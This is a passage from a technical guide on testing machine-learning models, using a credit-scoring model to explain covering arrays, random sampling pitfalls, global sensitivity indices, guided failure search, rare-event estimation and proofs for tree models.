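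A decision can also depend on many variables even if they don't interact in the trees' total. Imagine a model with 23 two-valued inputs, each of which adds the same small amount to the total if it has its riskier value. The lender refuses a customer only if at least 20 inputs have their riskier values. Only 2,048 of the 8,388,608 combinations, or one in 4,096, lead to a refusal, and no six values are enough to cause one. An array of strength 6 could therefore miss every refusal, but a single test with every input at its riskier value would find one.

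Researchers have nevertheless applied the idea to neural networks. *TestifAI* (2026), on testing image models and other deep learning systems, describes the low number of variables as an assumption of combinatorial testing, and mentions earlier work that sampled pairs of real-world disturbances. *DeepCT*, described in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), generates inputs until it has covered combinations of activity among the network's neurons, which can take a lot of computation for large models. Another method, *LV-CIT*, checks whether an image classifier recognises every combination of a given number of labels. *CIT4DNN* divides a compressed representation of the inputs into regions and covers combinations of those regions.

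With such models, the tester has to decide what counts as a variable. *M³-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, explains how this choice changes the guarantee. Suppose there are four kinds of change to the image and four to the question, each at three strengths. That makes 12 versions of the image and 12 of the question. If the tester treats the image version and the question version as two variables, covering every pair takes all 144 combinations. If the kind and strength of each change are separate variables, there are four variables, and 16 tests can cover every pair. Both designs have complete pairwise coverage, but the second leaves out 128 of the 144 combinations.

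The evidence that coverage predicts how well tests find faults is stronger for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets on open-source software and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects. For neural networks, *M³-Test* cites an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily come with better defect detection, so it judges test sets by the failures they expose.

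Even for ordinary programs, covering arrays don't reliably outperform plain random testing. Kuhn and colleagues report that earlier comparisons of the two reached conflicting results. In one, pairwise arrays detected slightly fewer events than the same number of random tests. Kuhn and colleagues suggest this may be because the arrays, though they covered slightly more combinations of three variables (75.8 against 73.5 per cent), covered fewer combinations of four (42.9 against 49.9) and five (21.7 against 30.6). With 25 variables of ten values each, a set of random tests the same size as the strength-4 array covers 99.6 per cent of the combinations of four.

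Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved in *Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* that random testing approaches the effectiveness of covering arrays as the number of features grows, provided that any combination of features is allowed. When some combinations are not allowed, random testing can be arbitrarily worse. Suppose a feature can be on only if 20 other features are all off. The feature is then on in just one of 1,048,577 valid combinations, so a random draw will almost never produce that combination, while a covering array has to include it.

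For the credit model, where each run takes almost no time, the tester can simply draw more random combinations. Covering arrays are more useful when each test is slow, when a person has to judge the answer, or when the sample must include a rare combination.

### A million rows on a single line

Random testing works only if the rows are random. A million independent rows with ten slices per variable would almost certainly contain every combination of slices for any four variables, and about 63 per cent of the combinations for any six. Hall's million rows, described earlier, covered far fewer because the code reset the random seed for every column.

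To see the effect, work out how far each value lies along the range it was drawn from:

u = (value − lower end) / (upper end − lower end)

Hall extended each range by 33 per cent of the value at either end. Credit limits in the test data run from 10,000 to 1,000,000 dollars, so the sampled range is 6,700 to 1,330,000. The credit limit in the first printed row is 1,236,861, which gives

u = (1,236,861 − 6,700) / (1,330,000 − 6,700) = 0.9296

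The same calculation for other variables, and for the second row, gives:

| Variable | Sampled range | First row | u | Second row | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 6,700 to 1,330,000 | 1,236,861 | 0.9296 | 425,360 | 0.3164 |
| Sex | 0.67 to 2.66 | 2.520 | 0.9296 | 1.300 | 0.3164 |
| Education | 0 to 7.98 | 7.418 | 0.9296 | 2.525 | 0.3164 |
| Latest repayment status | −2.66 to 10.64 | 9.704 | 0.9296 | 1.548 | 0.3164 |

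If a_j and b_j are the ends of the range for variable j, every row therefore has the form

x_j = a_j + u · (b_j − a_j), with the same u for all j

This equation describes a straight line through a 23-dimensional space, from the corner where every variable is at its lower end to the corner where all are at their upper end. On this line, anyone who is two months late in September is also two months late in the other five months, has a credit limit of about 470,000 dollars and is about 44 years old. The million rows include nobody who is two months late and has a small limit, although the real data includes such a customer, the 24-year-old.

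In the second version, about 15 per cent of the values are deleted, but the remaining values in each row still share the same u.

The extreme scores Hall found are real responses of the model and can still expose failures, but the run is poor evidence that nothing more extreme exists. Without missing values, the lowest score in the million rows was 0.0032. Hall got a lower score, 0.0019, by giving the lowest-scored test customer the best repayment status.

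The fix is to set the seed once, before the code fills the first column. The run is then just as reproducible, and each column gets its own random numbers. A tester should also check the generated rows before looking at any scores.

The quickest check is to look at the table of correlations. For a million independent rows, a typical correlation would be about 0.001 (1/√1,000,000), positive or negative. In Hall's run without missing values, every correlation is exactly 1. If the tester has deliberately correlated some variables, as with the six bills, their correlations should match the intended ones.

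Correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so the tester should also plot pairs of columns. Points from independent columns spread across the whole plot, while Hall's rows form a diagonal line. A plot also shows curved relationships, even when the correlation is zero. For example, the second variable might be high at both ends of the first variable's range and low in the middle.

With 23 variables there are 253 such plots, so counting the combinations by computer is easier. If the tester divides each sampled range into ten equal slices, every pair of variables has 100 combinations of slices. Hall's million rows fill only ten of them, and only ten of the 1,000 combinations for any three variables. The counts should go beyond pairs, because the small array built above contains every pair of values and has zero correlations, but includes only four of the eight combinations of three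 values. For variables with categories, the tester should count the actual categories instead of slices. Doing so would have shown that the grid around the 24-year-old never included a repayment status of 2.

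## Measure which variables and interactions drive the output

Global sensitivity analysis varies all of a model's inputs over their ranges and divides the variation in the output among them. Suppose a lender varies all 23 inputs together and gets 10,000 scores between 0.03 and 0.9. Counting the combinations it tested shows whether it covered the inputs, but not which of them changed the scores. The lender may want to know how much of the variation comes from the latest repayment status, whether the bills matter only for customers who pay late, and which inputs it can leave out of slower tests.

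A small function with an interaction shows how the methods work:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Let each input be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the function has these values:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 0 | −2 |
| x₁ = 1 | −2 | 4 |

One-at-a-time testing from the origin gives f(x₁, 0) = x₁ and f(0, x₂) = x₂, because the last term is zero whenever either input is zero. A tester would conclude that the output is the sum of the inputs. The tester would then predict 2 when both inputs are 1 and −2 when both are −1, but the true values are 4 and 0.

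### Screening with elementary effects

One remedy that takes little compute is to repeat the single changes from many starting points. Morris proposed this in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*, for models that have many inputs and are too complicated to analyse mathematically. The method doesn't require that only a few inputs matter, or that the output always moves in one direction as an input rises.

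The tester first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and picks a random starting point. They move one input by a fixed step Δ and run the model, then move a second input from the new point, and so on until every input has moved once. This path is a trajectory. With k inputs it has k + 1 points, and each step gives the elementary effect of one input:

EEᵢ = (f(x + Δ·eᵢ) − f(x)) / Δ

Here eᵢ means that only input i moves. After R trajectories from different starting points, the tester has R elementary effects for each input and summarises them with two numbers, the mean absolute effect and the spread:

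μ*ᵢ = (|EEᵢ⁽¹⁾| + … + |EEᵢ⁽ᴿ⁾|) / R

σᵢ = the standard deviation of the R values of EEᵢ

If μ* is small, the input has little effect. If μ* is large and σ is small, the input has much the same effect everywhere, so the output is roughly linear in it. If both are large, the effect depends on where the tester measures it, either because the output is nonlinear in that input or because the input interacts with others. The tester can't distinguish between these two causes using μ* and σ alone.

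In the small function, raising x₁ from −1 to 1 changes the output by 3 per unit when x₂ is 1 and by −1 per unit when x₂ is −1. The mean absolute effect is 2, and the spread is also 2, a clear sign that x₁ interacts with x₂. The ordinary mean is only 1 because the two effects partly cancel. For this reason, *Procedure*, in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a library that approximates slow simulators, recommends using the absolute values.

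Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, try the method on a simple model of a river that may overflow a dyke. The model has eight inputs, so five trajectories took 45 runs. Five inputs mattered for the height of the overflow, and the spreads of their effects were small. Four inputs, including the dyke's height, had large effects on the cost of the dyke, with large spreads. Three inputs, including the river's width, affected neither output, so Iooss and Lemaître held them constant.

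They then fitted a straight-line regression to 100 new runs. In this regression, the height of the dyke explained 0 per cent of the variation in cost, although it had been one of the strongest inputs in the screening. The likely reason is that a higher dyke reduces the costs of flooding and maintenance but, above eight metres, costs more to build. A straight line fitted through both the fall and the rise in cost is almost flat.

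With 23 inputs, the credit model needs 24 runs per trajectory. The mogp-emulator guide advises at least ten trajectories for more than about ten inputs and gives a usual range of 10 to 50, which would be 240 to 1,200 runs for this model.

Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) warn in *The future of sensitivity analysis* that the step size can profoundly affect the results and that analysts generally overlook it. The problem is severe for tree-based models, whose scores change only at thresholds. Suppose the score jumps by 0.3 at one threshold of an input. With a step of 0.01, only about one trajectory in 100 crosses the threshold, where the elementary effect is 30, so a tester with 20 trajectories would probably see no effect. Morris's suggested step is slightly more than half the range. On a grid of four values it is two thirds of the range, and on average at least half of such steps would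 cross the threshold, wherever it is.

The tester can also return to the starting point after each change, so that every change in a round is made to the same base row. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) calls this a radial design and finds that it works better than Morris's trajectories. One-at-a-time testing is a radial design with a single starting point, so a team that already changes one input at a time around one customer only has to repeat the procedure around many others.

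### Splitting up the variance

Elementary effects only rank the inputs, while variance-based indices measure the share of the output's variation that each input explains. Analysts usually call them Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who set out the full method in 1993.

Suppose the inputs are independent, and let V be the variance of the output when all of them vary. Hold xᵢ at one value and average the output over all the other inputs. This average, E(f | xᵢ), is a function of xᵢ alone. If it changes a lot as xᵢ changes, then xᵢ matters by itself. The first-order index is the variance of this average as a share of the total:

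Sᵢ = Var(E(f | xᵢ)) / V

To find the contribution of interactions, write the function as a sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on:

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(x₁, …, xₖ)

The constant f₀ is the mean output, and fᵢ is E(f | xᵢ) − f₀. The pair term fᵢⱼ is whatever is left of E(f | xᵢ, xⱼ) after subtracting f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. Built this way, each term averages to zero over any one of its inputs. If the inputs are independent, the product of two different terms therefore also averages to zero, and the variances simply add up:

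V = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

The small function is already in this form. Its mean is 0, its single-input terms are x₁ and x₂, and its pair term is 2x₁x₂. Their variances are 1, 1 and 4, so V is 6. Each first-order index is 1/6, and the interaction accounts for the other 4/6, or two thirds of the variance. One-at-a-time testing at the origin sees none of that two thirds. (The result holds for any independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, not only for −1 and 1.)

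With k inputs there are 2ᵏ − 1 terms, which for the credit model is 8,388,607. Nobody estimates them all. Analysts usually add a second number for each input, the total index, which includes every term that involves the input. It is also the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed:

Tᵢ = E(Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)) / V

The table of four values confirms this for x₁. If x₂ is 1, the output is −2 or 4, with a variance of 9. If x₂ is −1, the output is 0 or −2, with a variance of 1. The two variances average 5, so T₁ is 5/6, the sum of the first-order 1/6 and the interaction's 4/6. T₂ is also 5/6.

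The two total indices add up to 10/6 because both include the interaction. As *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains, total indices sum to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if the model is additive. An input with a first-order index of zero can still affect the output. *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a standard test function whose third input affects the output only through its interaction with the first. A tester deciding whether to drop an input should therefore check its total index.

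These shares depend on how much the inputs vary. If x₂ had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the variance would be 1 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 1.05, and the interaction's share would fall from 67 per cent to under 4, even though the function is the same. A report that gives indices without the input ranges is therefore of little use.

### Two sets of rows, and 25 runs for each pair

The standard sampling scheme uses two independent sets of N rows, A and B. For each input i, the tester makes a hybrid set that copies A but takes column i from B. With one row from each set and three of the credit model's inputs, it looks like this:

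| Row | Latest payment | Credit limit | Latest bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On time | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| B | Two months late | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Hybrid 1 | Two months late | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Hybrid 2 | On time | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Hybrid 3 | On time | 200,000 | 30,000 |

The row from A and its hybrid i differ only in input i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance, so the total index is approximately

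Tᵢ ≈ Σ (f(A) − f(hybrid i))² / (2N·V)

The row from B and hybrid i have only input i in common. Any tendency for their outputs to be high or low together must come from that input, which gives the first-order index:

Sᵢ ≈ Σ f(B) · (f(hybrid i) − f(A)) / (N·V)

The scheme uses two original sets and k hybrid sets, so it takes N(k + 2) runs, or 25N for 23 inputs. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one index to within 10 per cent can take about 10,000 runs. With N set to 10,000, the credit model would need 250,000 runs, which would take about four minutes at a thousand runs a second. A simulator that takes a minute per run would need 174 days. Evenly spread sequences can sometimes cut the number of runs by a factor of ten.

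More elaborate versions don't necessarily do better. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* that designs with two base sets outperformed those with more. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) found that Jansen's squared-difference formula, given above, was among the most accurate for the total index.

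Testers should repeat the calculation with increasing N and check that the indices settle down. In a model of heart signals with 14 inputs, presented by Venton and Wright, they did so above roughly 700 samples. With too few runs, an estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a true index. Some analysts treat negative values as zero. Venton and Wright advise against this because nobody can tell from one unsettled estimate where it will end up. They are right about large negative values, but when the true first-order index is zero, small estimates on either side of zero are normal at any sample size. Testers can use a confidence interval to tell the two cases apart.

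The tester also has to choose which output to analyse, because converting the trees' total, F, into a probability can add interactions that F doesn't have. A lender that cares about changes in the score should analyse the score, while someone studying how the trees combine inputs should analyse F.

### How often published analyses explore the inputs

In a review published in its final form in 2019, Saltelli and colleagues investigated how often modellers use methods like these. They searched Scopus for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields, reasoning that researchers copy highly cited work. Because some articles belonged to several fields, this left 324 to review. Of these, 44 contained no relevant analysis or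 varied only one factor.

For each of the remaining 280 papers, the reviewers recorded whether the analysis varied factors together or one at a time, and whether the model was linear. They accepted even simple global methods, such as random sampling followed by scatterplots. Their main finding was that 42 per cent of the papers failed the elementary requirement to explore the input space.

The sensitivity analysis changed one factor at a time in 34 per cent of papers, was global in 41 per cent, and was unclear or absent in 25 per cent. Only 7 per cent of the models were clearly linear, for which changing one factor at a time is adequate, while 61 per cent were clearly nonlinear. According to the review's conclusion, up to 65 per cent of papers used inadequate methods, and the share would still be over 20 per cent if every model of unclear form was linear. The 42 per cent is therefore one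 point in a wide range. The reviewers didn't rerun any of the models, so although they showed that many analyses couldn't have detected interactions, they didn't show that the published conclusions were wrong.

The use of global methods differed a lot between fields. More than 70 per cent of papers in immunology and microbiology used them, compared with about half in engineering, 20 per cent in business and management, and 10 per cent in pharmacology and toxicology. Some of these figures rest on only about 20 papers. In medicine and in economics, researchers often varied all the inputs together to find the overall uncertainty, then changed one input at a time to explain it, although they could have used scatterplots of the runs they already had.

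Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as poor training in statistics and the habit of copying influential papers. Another is that moving many factors at once makes a model more likely to crash or misbehave. This helps testers, and the reviewers remark that a global analysis usually finds errors in the model. A less innocent reason is that an honest analysis may produce a range of outcomes too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned it.

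### The 940 parameters of CovidSim

CovidSim, built at Imperial College London, simulates an epidemic among individuals who meet in households, schools, workplaces and elsewhere. In March 2020 it helped move the British government towards suppressing the coronavirus. In 2021, researchers from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published an analysis of how the model's predictions depended on its parameters.

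The team counted 940 parameters in the input files. Many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in simulations of COVID-19 at the time. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the team chose 60 to vary and gave each a uniform distribution with limits based on data or expert judgement. After three exploratory rounds, it kept 19 for the final analysis.

Even with 19 parameters, the two-set scheme would take 21N runs, so the team's limit of 3,000 runs per scenario would have allowed an N of about 140. They instead fitted a polynomial to the model's output, adding runs at each stage where the polynomial's predictions were worst. Parameters with little effect received few runs. If the product of any two different terms in the polynomial averages to zero, calculating the indices then takes almost no further computation. The small function has this form, with coefficients of 1, 1 and 2,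 and squaring them gives the variances of 1, 1 and 4.

The team analysed deaths over 800 days in two scenarios with different infection rates and different triggers for closing schools and imposing social distancing. Three parameters dominated the results. The time between catching the virus and becoming infectious mattered most at the start, while the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before isolating cases mattered most later.

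| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the three main parameters separately | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance explained by all 19 separately | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Relative variation of the output, compared with that of the inputs | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |

Interactions therefore accounted for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the variance, far less than in the small function. The last row compares standard deviations as a share of the mean. In CovidSim, inputs that varied by about 20 per cent on average produced predicted deaths that varied by 61 per cent in the first scenario and 39 per cent in the second.

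The original report had predicted 8,700 deaths in the first scenario. The mean across the team's runs was almost double the model's standard prediction, and the tail of the distribution reached five to six times the original figure. A minister who saw only the single number would not have known this. But even these wide distributions did not contain the actual course of British deaths. The team concluded that the problem lay in the model's structure and the choice of scenario as well as in uncertainty about the parameters.

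The team never varied 880 of the parameters, which also limits the result. Expert advice was the only practical way to choose among so many, but any input the experts wrongly thought harmless would have stayed at its default in every run.

### Uses on machine-learning models

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, applied the same polynomial approach to two image classifiers. For the first, which detects defects in welds, they made 1,000 versions of one image with different brightness, rotation and tilt, then converted the predicted probability to an unbounded scale and analysed it.

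| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

About 35 per cent of the variance came from interactions. The rows that involve tilt add up to a total index of 0.689, so a factory should control the camera's tilt first.

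The second classifier checks the emblems on BMW cars. Bahr and colleagues took 100 photographs, changing the lighting and turning the emblem by hand. Brightness alone accounted for 0.229 of the variance, rotation alone for 0.368, and the interaction between them for 0.403. Testing brightness and rotation separately would have missed the interaction, which was the largest effect. Some of this interaction may be an artefact of the test, though, because the brightness range started at zero, and rotating the emblem makes no difference in complete darkness. The weld results also apply to a single image, so another weld could have quite different indices.

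*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) covers models whose inputs the tester can't set. It estimates first-order indices from whatever input and output data are available, and tests this on two neural networks that run on analogue hardware, with about 10,000 and 200,000 input parameters. Programming those parameters more precisely makes the predictions vary less but uses more energy, so the indices show which parameters are worth programming more precisely. The method doesn't yet estimate interactions, which, according to the paper, are likely to be important in such networks.

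In *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, Vannucci (2026) trains a model on existing observations and uses it to estimate the first-order indices. A second index measures how much predictions worsen when an input is unavailable, across different subsets of the other inputs. A lender could apply this method to a supplier's past scores if the supplier won't let the lender run its model. The results would then describe the lender's approximation of that model, and the approximation may have smoothed out the jumps that a stability test is meant to find.

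### When the inputs depend on one another

Bahr and colleagues could vary brightness and rotation independently because they controlled both. Credit variables are related, so the hybrid rows described above, which give one customer another customer's bill, can describe people who couldn't exist. If the tester samples realistic rows instead, the variances attributed to each variable and interaction may not add up to the output's total variance.

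Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The first-order index of x₂ is 0.9², or 0.81, even though x₂ does not appear in the model, because x₂ is a strong predictor of x₁. The first-order index of x₁ is 1, but its total index is only 0.19, because little variation remains in x₁ once x₂ is fixed. The two first-order indices add up to 1.81.

Shapley effects are one answer. They come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, apply it to variance. Let c(u) be the share of the variance that a set of inputs u explains, Var(E(f | x_u))/V. The tester imagines learning the values of the inputs one after another, notes how much c rises when input i arrives, and averages this over every possible order. For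 two inputs there are two orders:

Sh₁ = ½·[c(x₁) − 0] + ½·[c(x₁, x₂) − c(x₂)]

The results are never negative and always add up to 1. When the inputs are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so both inputs of the small function get 1/6 + 2/6 = 1/2. With many inputs there are too many orders to try them all (about 2.6 × 10²² for 23 inputs), so analysts sample them at random. Iooss and Prieur also replace slow models with a fast approximation.

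In the correlated example, Sh₁ is ½·1 + ½·(1 − 0.81) = 0.595, so x₂ gets a large share, 0.405, even though the model never uses it. That share may be reasonable if the question is where uncertainty about the output comes from, since measuring x₂ would reduce that uncertainty. For stability testing it can be seriously misleading, because changing x₂ alone would not move the score. A lender could find that sex has a positive Shapley effect in a model that doesn't use sex as an input.

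Another option is to group related inputs and exchange them together. The six repayment statuses, six bills and six payments would become three groups. With the five remaining inputs, the number of runs would fall from 25N to 10N. This only reduces the problem, because bills still depend on credit limits. Iooss and Prieur add that an analyst may need the indices of the individual inputs, which grouping doesn't provide.

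### Rare responses barely change the variance

An input with a small index causes little variation on average, but it can still have a large effect in rare cases. Suppose a credit model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and two unusual codes add 0.8 to the score when they occur together. If each code occurs independently in 1 per cent of applicants, one applicant in 10,000 has both. This adds about 0.8² × 0.0001 = 0.000064 to a variance of 0.0225, or less than 0.3 per cent. Both codes would look negligible, even though 100 out of every million applicants would be refused because of them. If the tester then fixed the codes at their usual values to save time, no later test could find the fault.

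Variance can also misdescribe ordinary outputs, since two distributions with the same mean and variance can have very different shapes. Venton and Wright describe indices that compare whole distributions. The δ index averages the area between the output's distribution when all inputs vary and its distribution when one input is fixed. The PAWN index uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. These indices can rank the inputs differently from Sobol' indices, but they don't solve the problem of the two codes. Fixing one code at its unusual value changes only 1 per cent of the scores, so the largest gap is about 0.01.

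A better approach is to calculate the indices for g instead of the score, where g is 1 if a row breaks the stability requirement and 0 if it doesn't. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) applies Shapley effects to failures in this way. If the two codes cause all the failures, each has a first-order index for g of about 0.01 and a total index of about 0.99. The total indices now identify both codes, and the gap between the first-order and total indices shows that the codes cause failures only in combination.

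But the sample has to contain some failures. A sample of 10,000 random rows would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. In those samples, g is always 0 and has no variance to divide. The tester then needs a method that searches for failures instead of relying on random sampling to find them. That search should include the inputs with small indices.

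## Search for the worst case, or prove that there is none

A random sweep can be very large and still miss a small group of failing rows. The chance that n random tests all pass, given earlier as (1 − p)^n for a failure rate of p, is roughly e^(−np). Suppose a model fails only when each of several variables falls in one particular tenth of its range, and the tester draws every variable evenly and independently:

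| Variables involved | Share of tests that fail | Chance that a million tests miss them all | Time needed for a 95% chance of finding one, at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 37% | 50 minutes |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 3.5 days |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% | 95 years |

A tester can do better by using the result of each run to choose the next one. For some models, a solver can also prove that no failure exists.

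### Follow the score towards a failure

A guided search needs a number that shows how close a test is to failing, because a bare pass or fail gives it no direction. For the lender's rule that a small change in the latest bill may move the score by at most 0.025, that number could be

s = |f(x′) − f(x)| − 0.025

The test fails when s is above zero, so the search tries to raise s.

For a neural network, software can calculate the gradient, which is the slope of s with respect to each input. The search moves all the inputs a small step in the direction that raises s fastest, resets any input outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, and repeats. Each run climbs only to a nearby peak, so testers start from many points.

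Gradients can help a lot in finding failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools for checking neural networks. The contest included 1,080 questions about small networks that classify sentences, and in 662 of them the network could misclassify some point in a given region. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that follows gradients, found all 662 failures. SobolBox, which spreads points evenly and refines the most promising ones without using the network's internals, found 203. But on SoundnessBench, a set of problems for testing the tools themselves, SuperSimple found no failures, while the contest's overall winner found 45.

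A boosted-tree model has no useful gradient, because its score is flat between thresholds. The tester can instead use local search, which tries moving each variable just past its next threshold, keeps the move that raises s most, and repeats until no single move helps. This would miss the two unusual codes described earlier, because they raise the score, by 0.8, only when they occur together, and the search would not keep a move that adds just one of them.

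Evolutionary search works with a population of rows. In differential evolution, a common version, the algorithm takes three rows a, b and c, forms a new candidate a + w·(b − c), mixes it with an existing row, and keeps the better of the mixed row and the existing one. Evolutionary search needs only the model's outputs, so a lender can use it on a supplier's model. It can change both codes at once, but only by luck, because s still doesn't indicate whether the search is getting closer.

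### Search for the line between two decisions

Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, look for pairs of rows that are almost identical but get different decisions. They score a pair by

d_out / (d_in + δ)

where d_out is 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they don't, d_in is the distance between the rows, and δ is a tiny distance that prevents division by zero. Their algorithm picks two training rows with different decisions and uses differential evolution to bring them together, until they differ by less than a thousandth of the range in every input.

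For numeric inputs, a tester could also do this by repeated halving. The tester runs the model on the midpoint between the two rows, keeps the half whose ends still get different decisions, and repeats. Ten halvings reduce the gap to 1/1,024 of its original size.

Finding one pair is easy, but finding pairs along the whole line is harder. Dobslaw and Feldt keep a set of 10 or 20 pairs and repeatedly try replacing the most crowded one with a new pair, accepting the swap if it increases the average distance between neighbours. They tried this on decision trees with up to seven successive questions, trained on one artificial and six public datasets. After 2,000 rounds, the pairs were 1.6 to 2.4 times as far from their two nearest neighbours as pairs that the algorithm had simply kept as it found them. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method maximises the same distance that the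 experiment measures. They did not test whether the pairs help people find faults.

The method needs some changes before a lender can use it. The experiments left out categorical inputs, which made up half of the inputs in one dataset. They also used ordinary distance on unscaled values, so in credit data a difference of 10,000 dollars in a bill would far outweigh a difference of two months in repayment status. The lender should rescale the variables first.

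A pair on either side of the line is not a failure in itself, because every useful model has such a line. A credit officer can judge whether the line is in a sensible place, especially where there are few real customers nearby. The two scores may also show a failure directly. If adding 10 dollars to the latest bill raises a score from 0.20 to 0.26, the change of 0.06 exceeds the lender's limit of 0.025.

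### Estimate the probability of a rare failure

A guided search can find a failure but can't show how common failures are, because it doesn't draw its rows at random. Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, can do both. It breaks one very small probability into a chain of larger ones:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K)

The levels L₁, L₂ and so on rise towards zero, the point of failure. The tester draws, say, 1,000 random tests and sets L₁ at the value of s that the top 10 per cent reach. The tester then replaces the other 900 with copies of the top 100. The algorithm moves each copy in 100 small random steps, rejecting any step that would bring s below L₁. This gives 1,000 varied tests that all reach L₁, and the tester uses their top 10 per cent to set L₂.

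If the sixth level is still below zero and 40 per cent of the tests that reach it are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. This estimate takes about 601,000 runs. Under ideal conditions it would typically be off by about a quarter, and plain random sampling would need about 45 million runs to be as precise.

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had set 500 requirements for the network, and exact methods had shown that it could violate 172 of them. Random sampling with 10 billion draws per requirement found no failure for 8 of those 172. Splitting found failures for all 172, usually in about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. It also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters,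 where its estimates agreed with those from random sampling.

If no failure exists, the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum, and report the probability as zero. This is a statistical estimate and doesn't prove that failures are impossible.

Splitting also needs s to rise gradually on the way to a failure. Its theory assumes that s varies continuously, but a tree model can give many rows exactly the same score, so the algorithm cannot rank them. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) addresses such outputs. No choice of levels would help with the two unusual codes, because rows with one code look no closer to failure than rows with neither.

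Importance sampling can find those codes by making rare values common in the test rows. Each code occurs in only 1 per cent of applicants, but if the tester puts each into half of the test rows, a quarter of the rows have both. To correct for this, the tester weights each of these rows by (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004. The estimated failure rate is then 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The method can fail if the tester makes the wrong values common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered distribution rarely reaches some of the failures, those failures can get very large weights and ruin the estimate.

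Researchers are now adapting these methods to language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling beat plain sampling on small models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method similar to splitting, giving more of the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

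### Prove it for a tree model

Tree models are hard to search but well suited to proof. Because the score changes only at thresholds, one run in each interval between thresholds covers every value of a variable. If a model has 400 thresholds for the latest bill, 401 runs show every score a given customer could get if only that bill changed. Doing this for all 8,940 test customers would take about an hour at a thousand runs a second. Varying two such variables together would take about 17 days and still cover only those customers.

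A solver can answer the question for every possible customer at once. Take a model with two trees that refuses a customer when their total is above zero:

- Tree 1 gives −0.5 if the credit limit is 50,000 dollars or more. Below that, it gives 0.3 if the latest bill is under 20,000 and 0.9 if it isn't.
- Tree 2 gives 0.1 if the credit limit is under 100,000. Otherwise, it gives −0.4 if the latest bill is under 30,000 and 0.2 if it isn't.

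Each tree has three leaves, which makes nine pairs, but only five of them are possible:

| Credit limit | Latest bill | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 | Under 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Under 50,000 | 20,000 or more | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Refuse |
| 50,000 to under 100,000 | Any | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Lend |
| 100,000 or more | Under 30,000 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 | Lend |
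| 100,000 or more | 30,000 or more | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | Lend |

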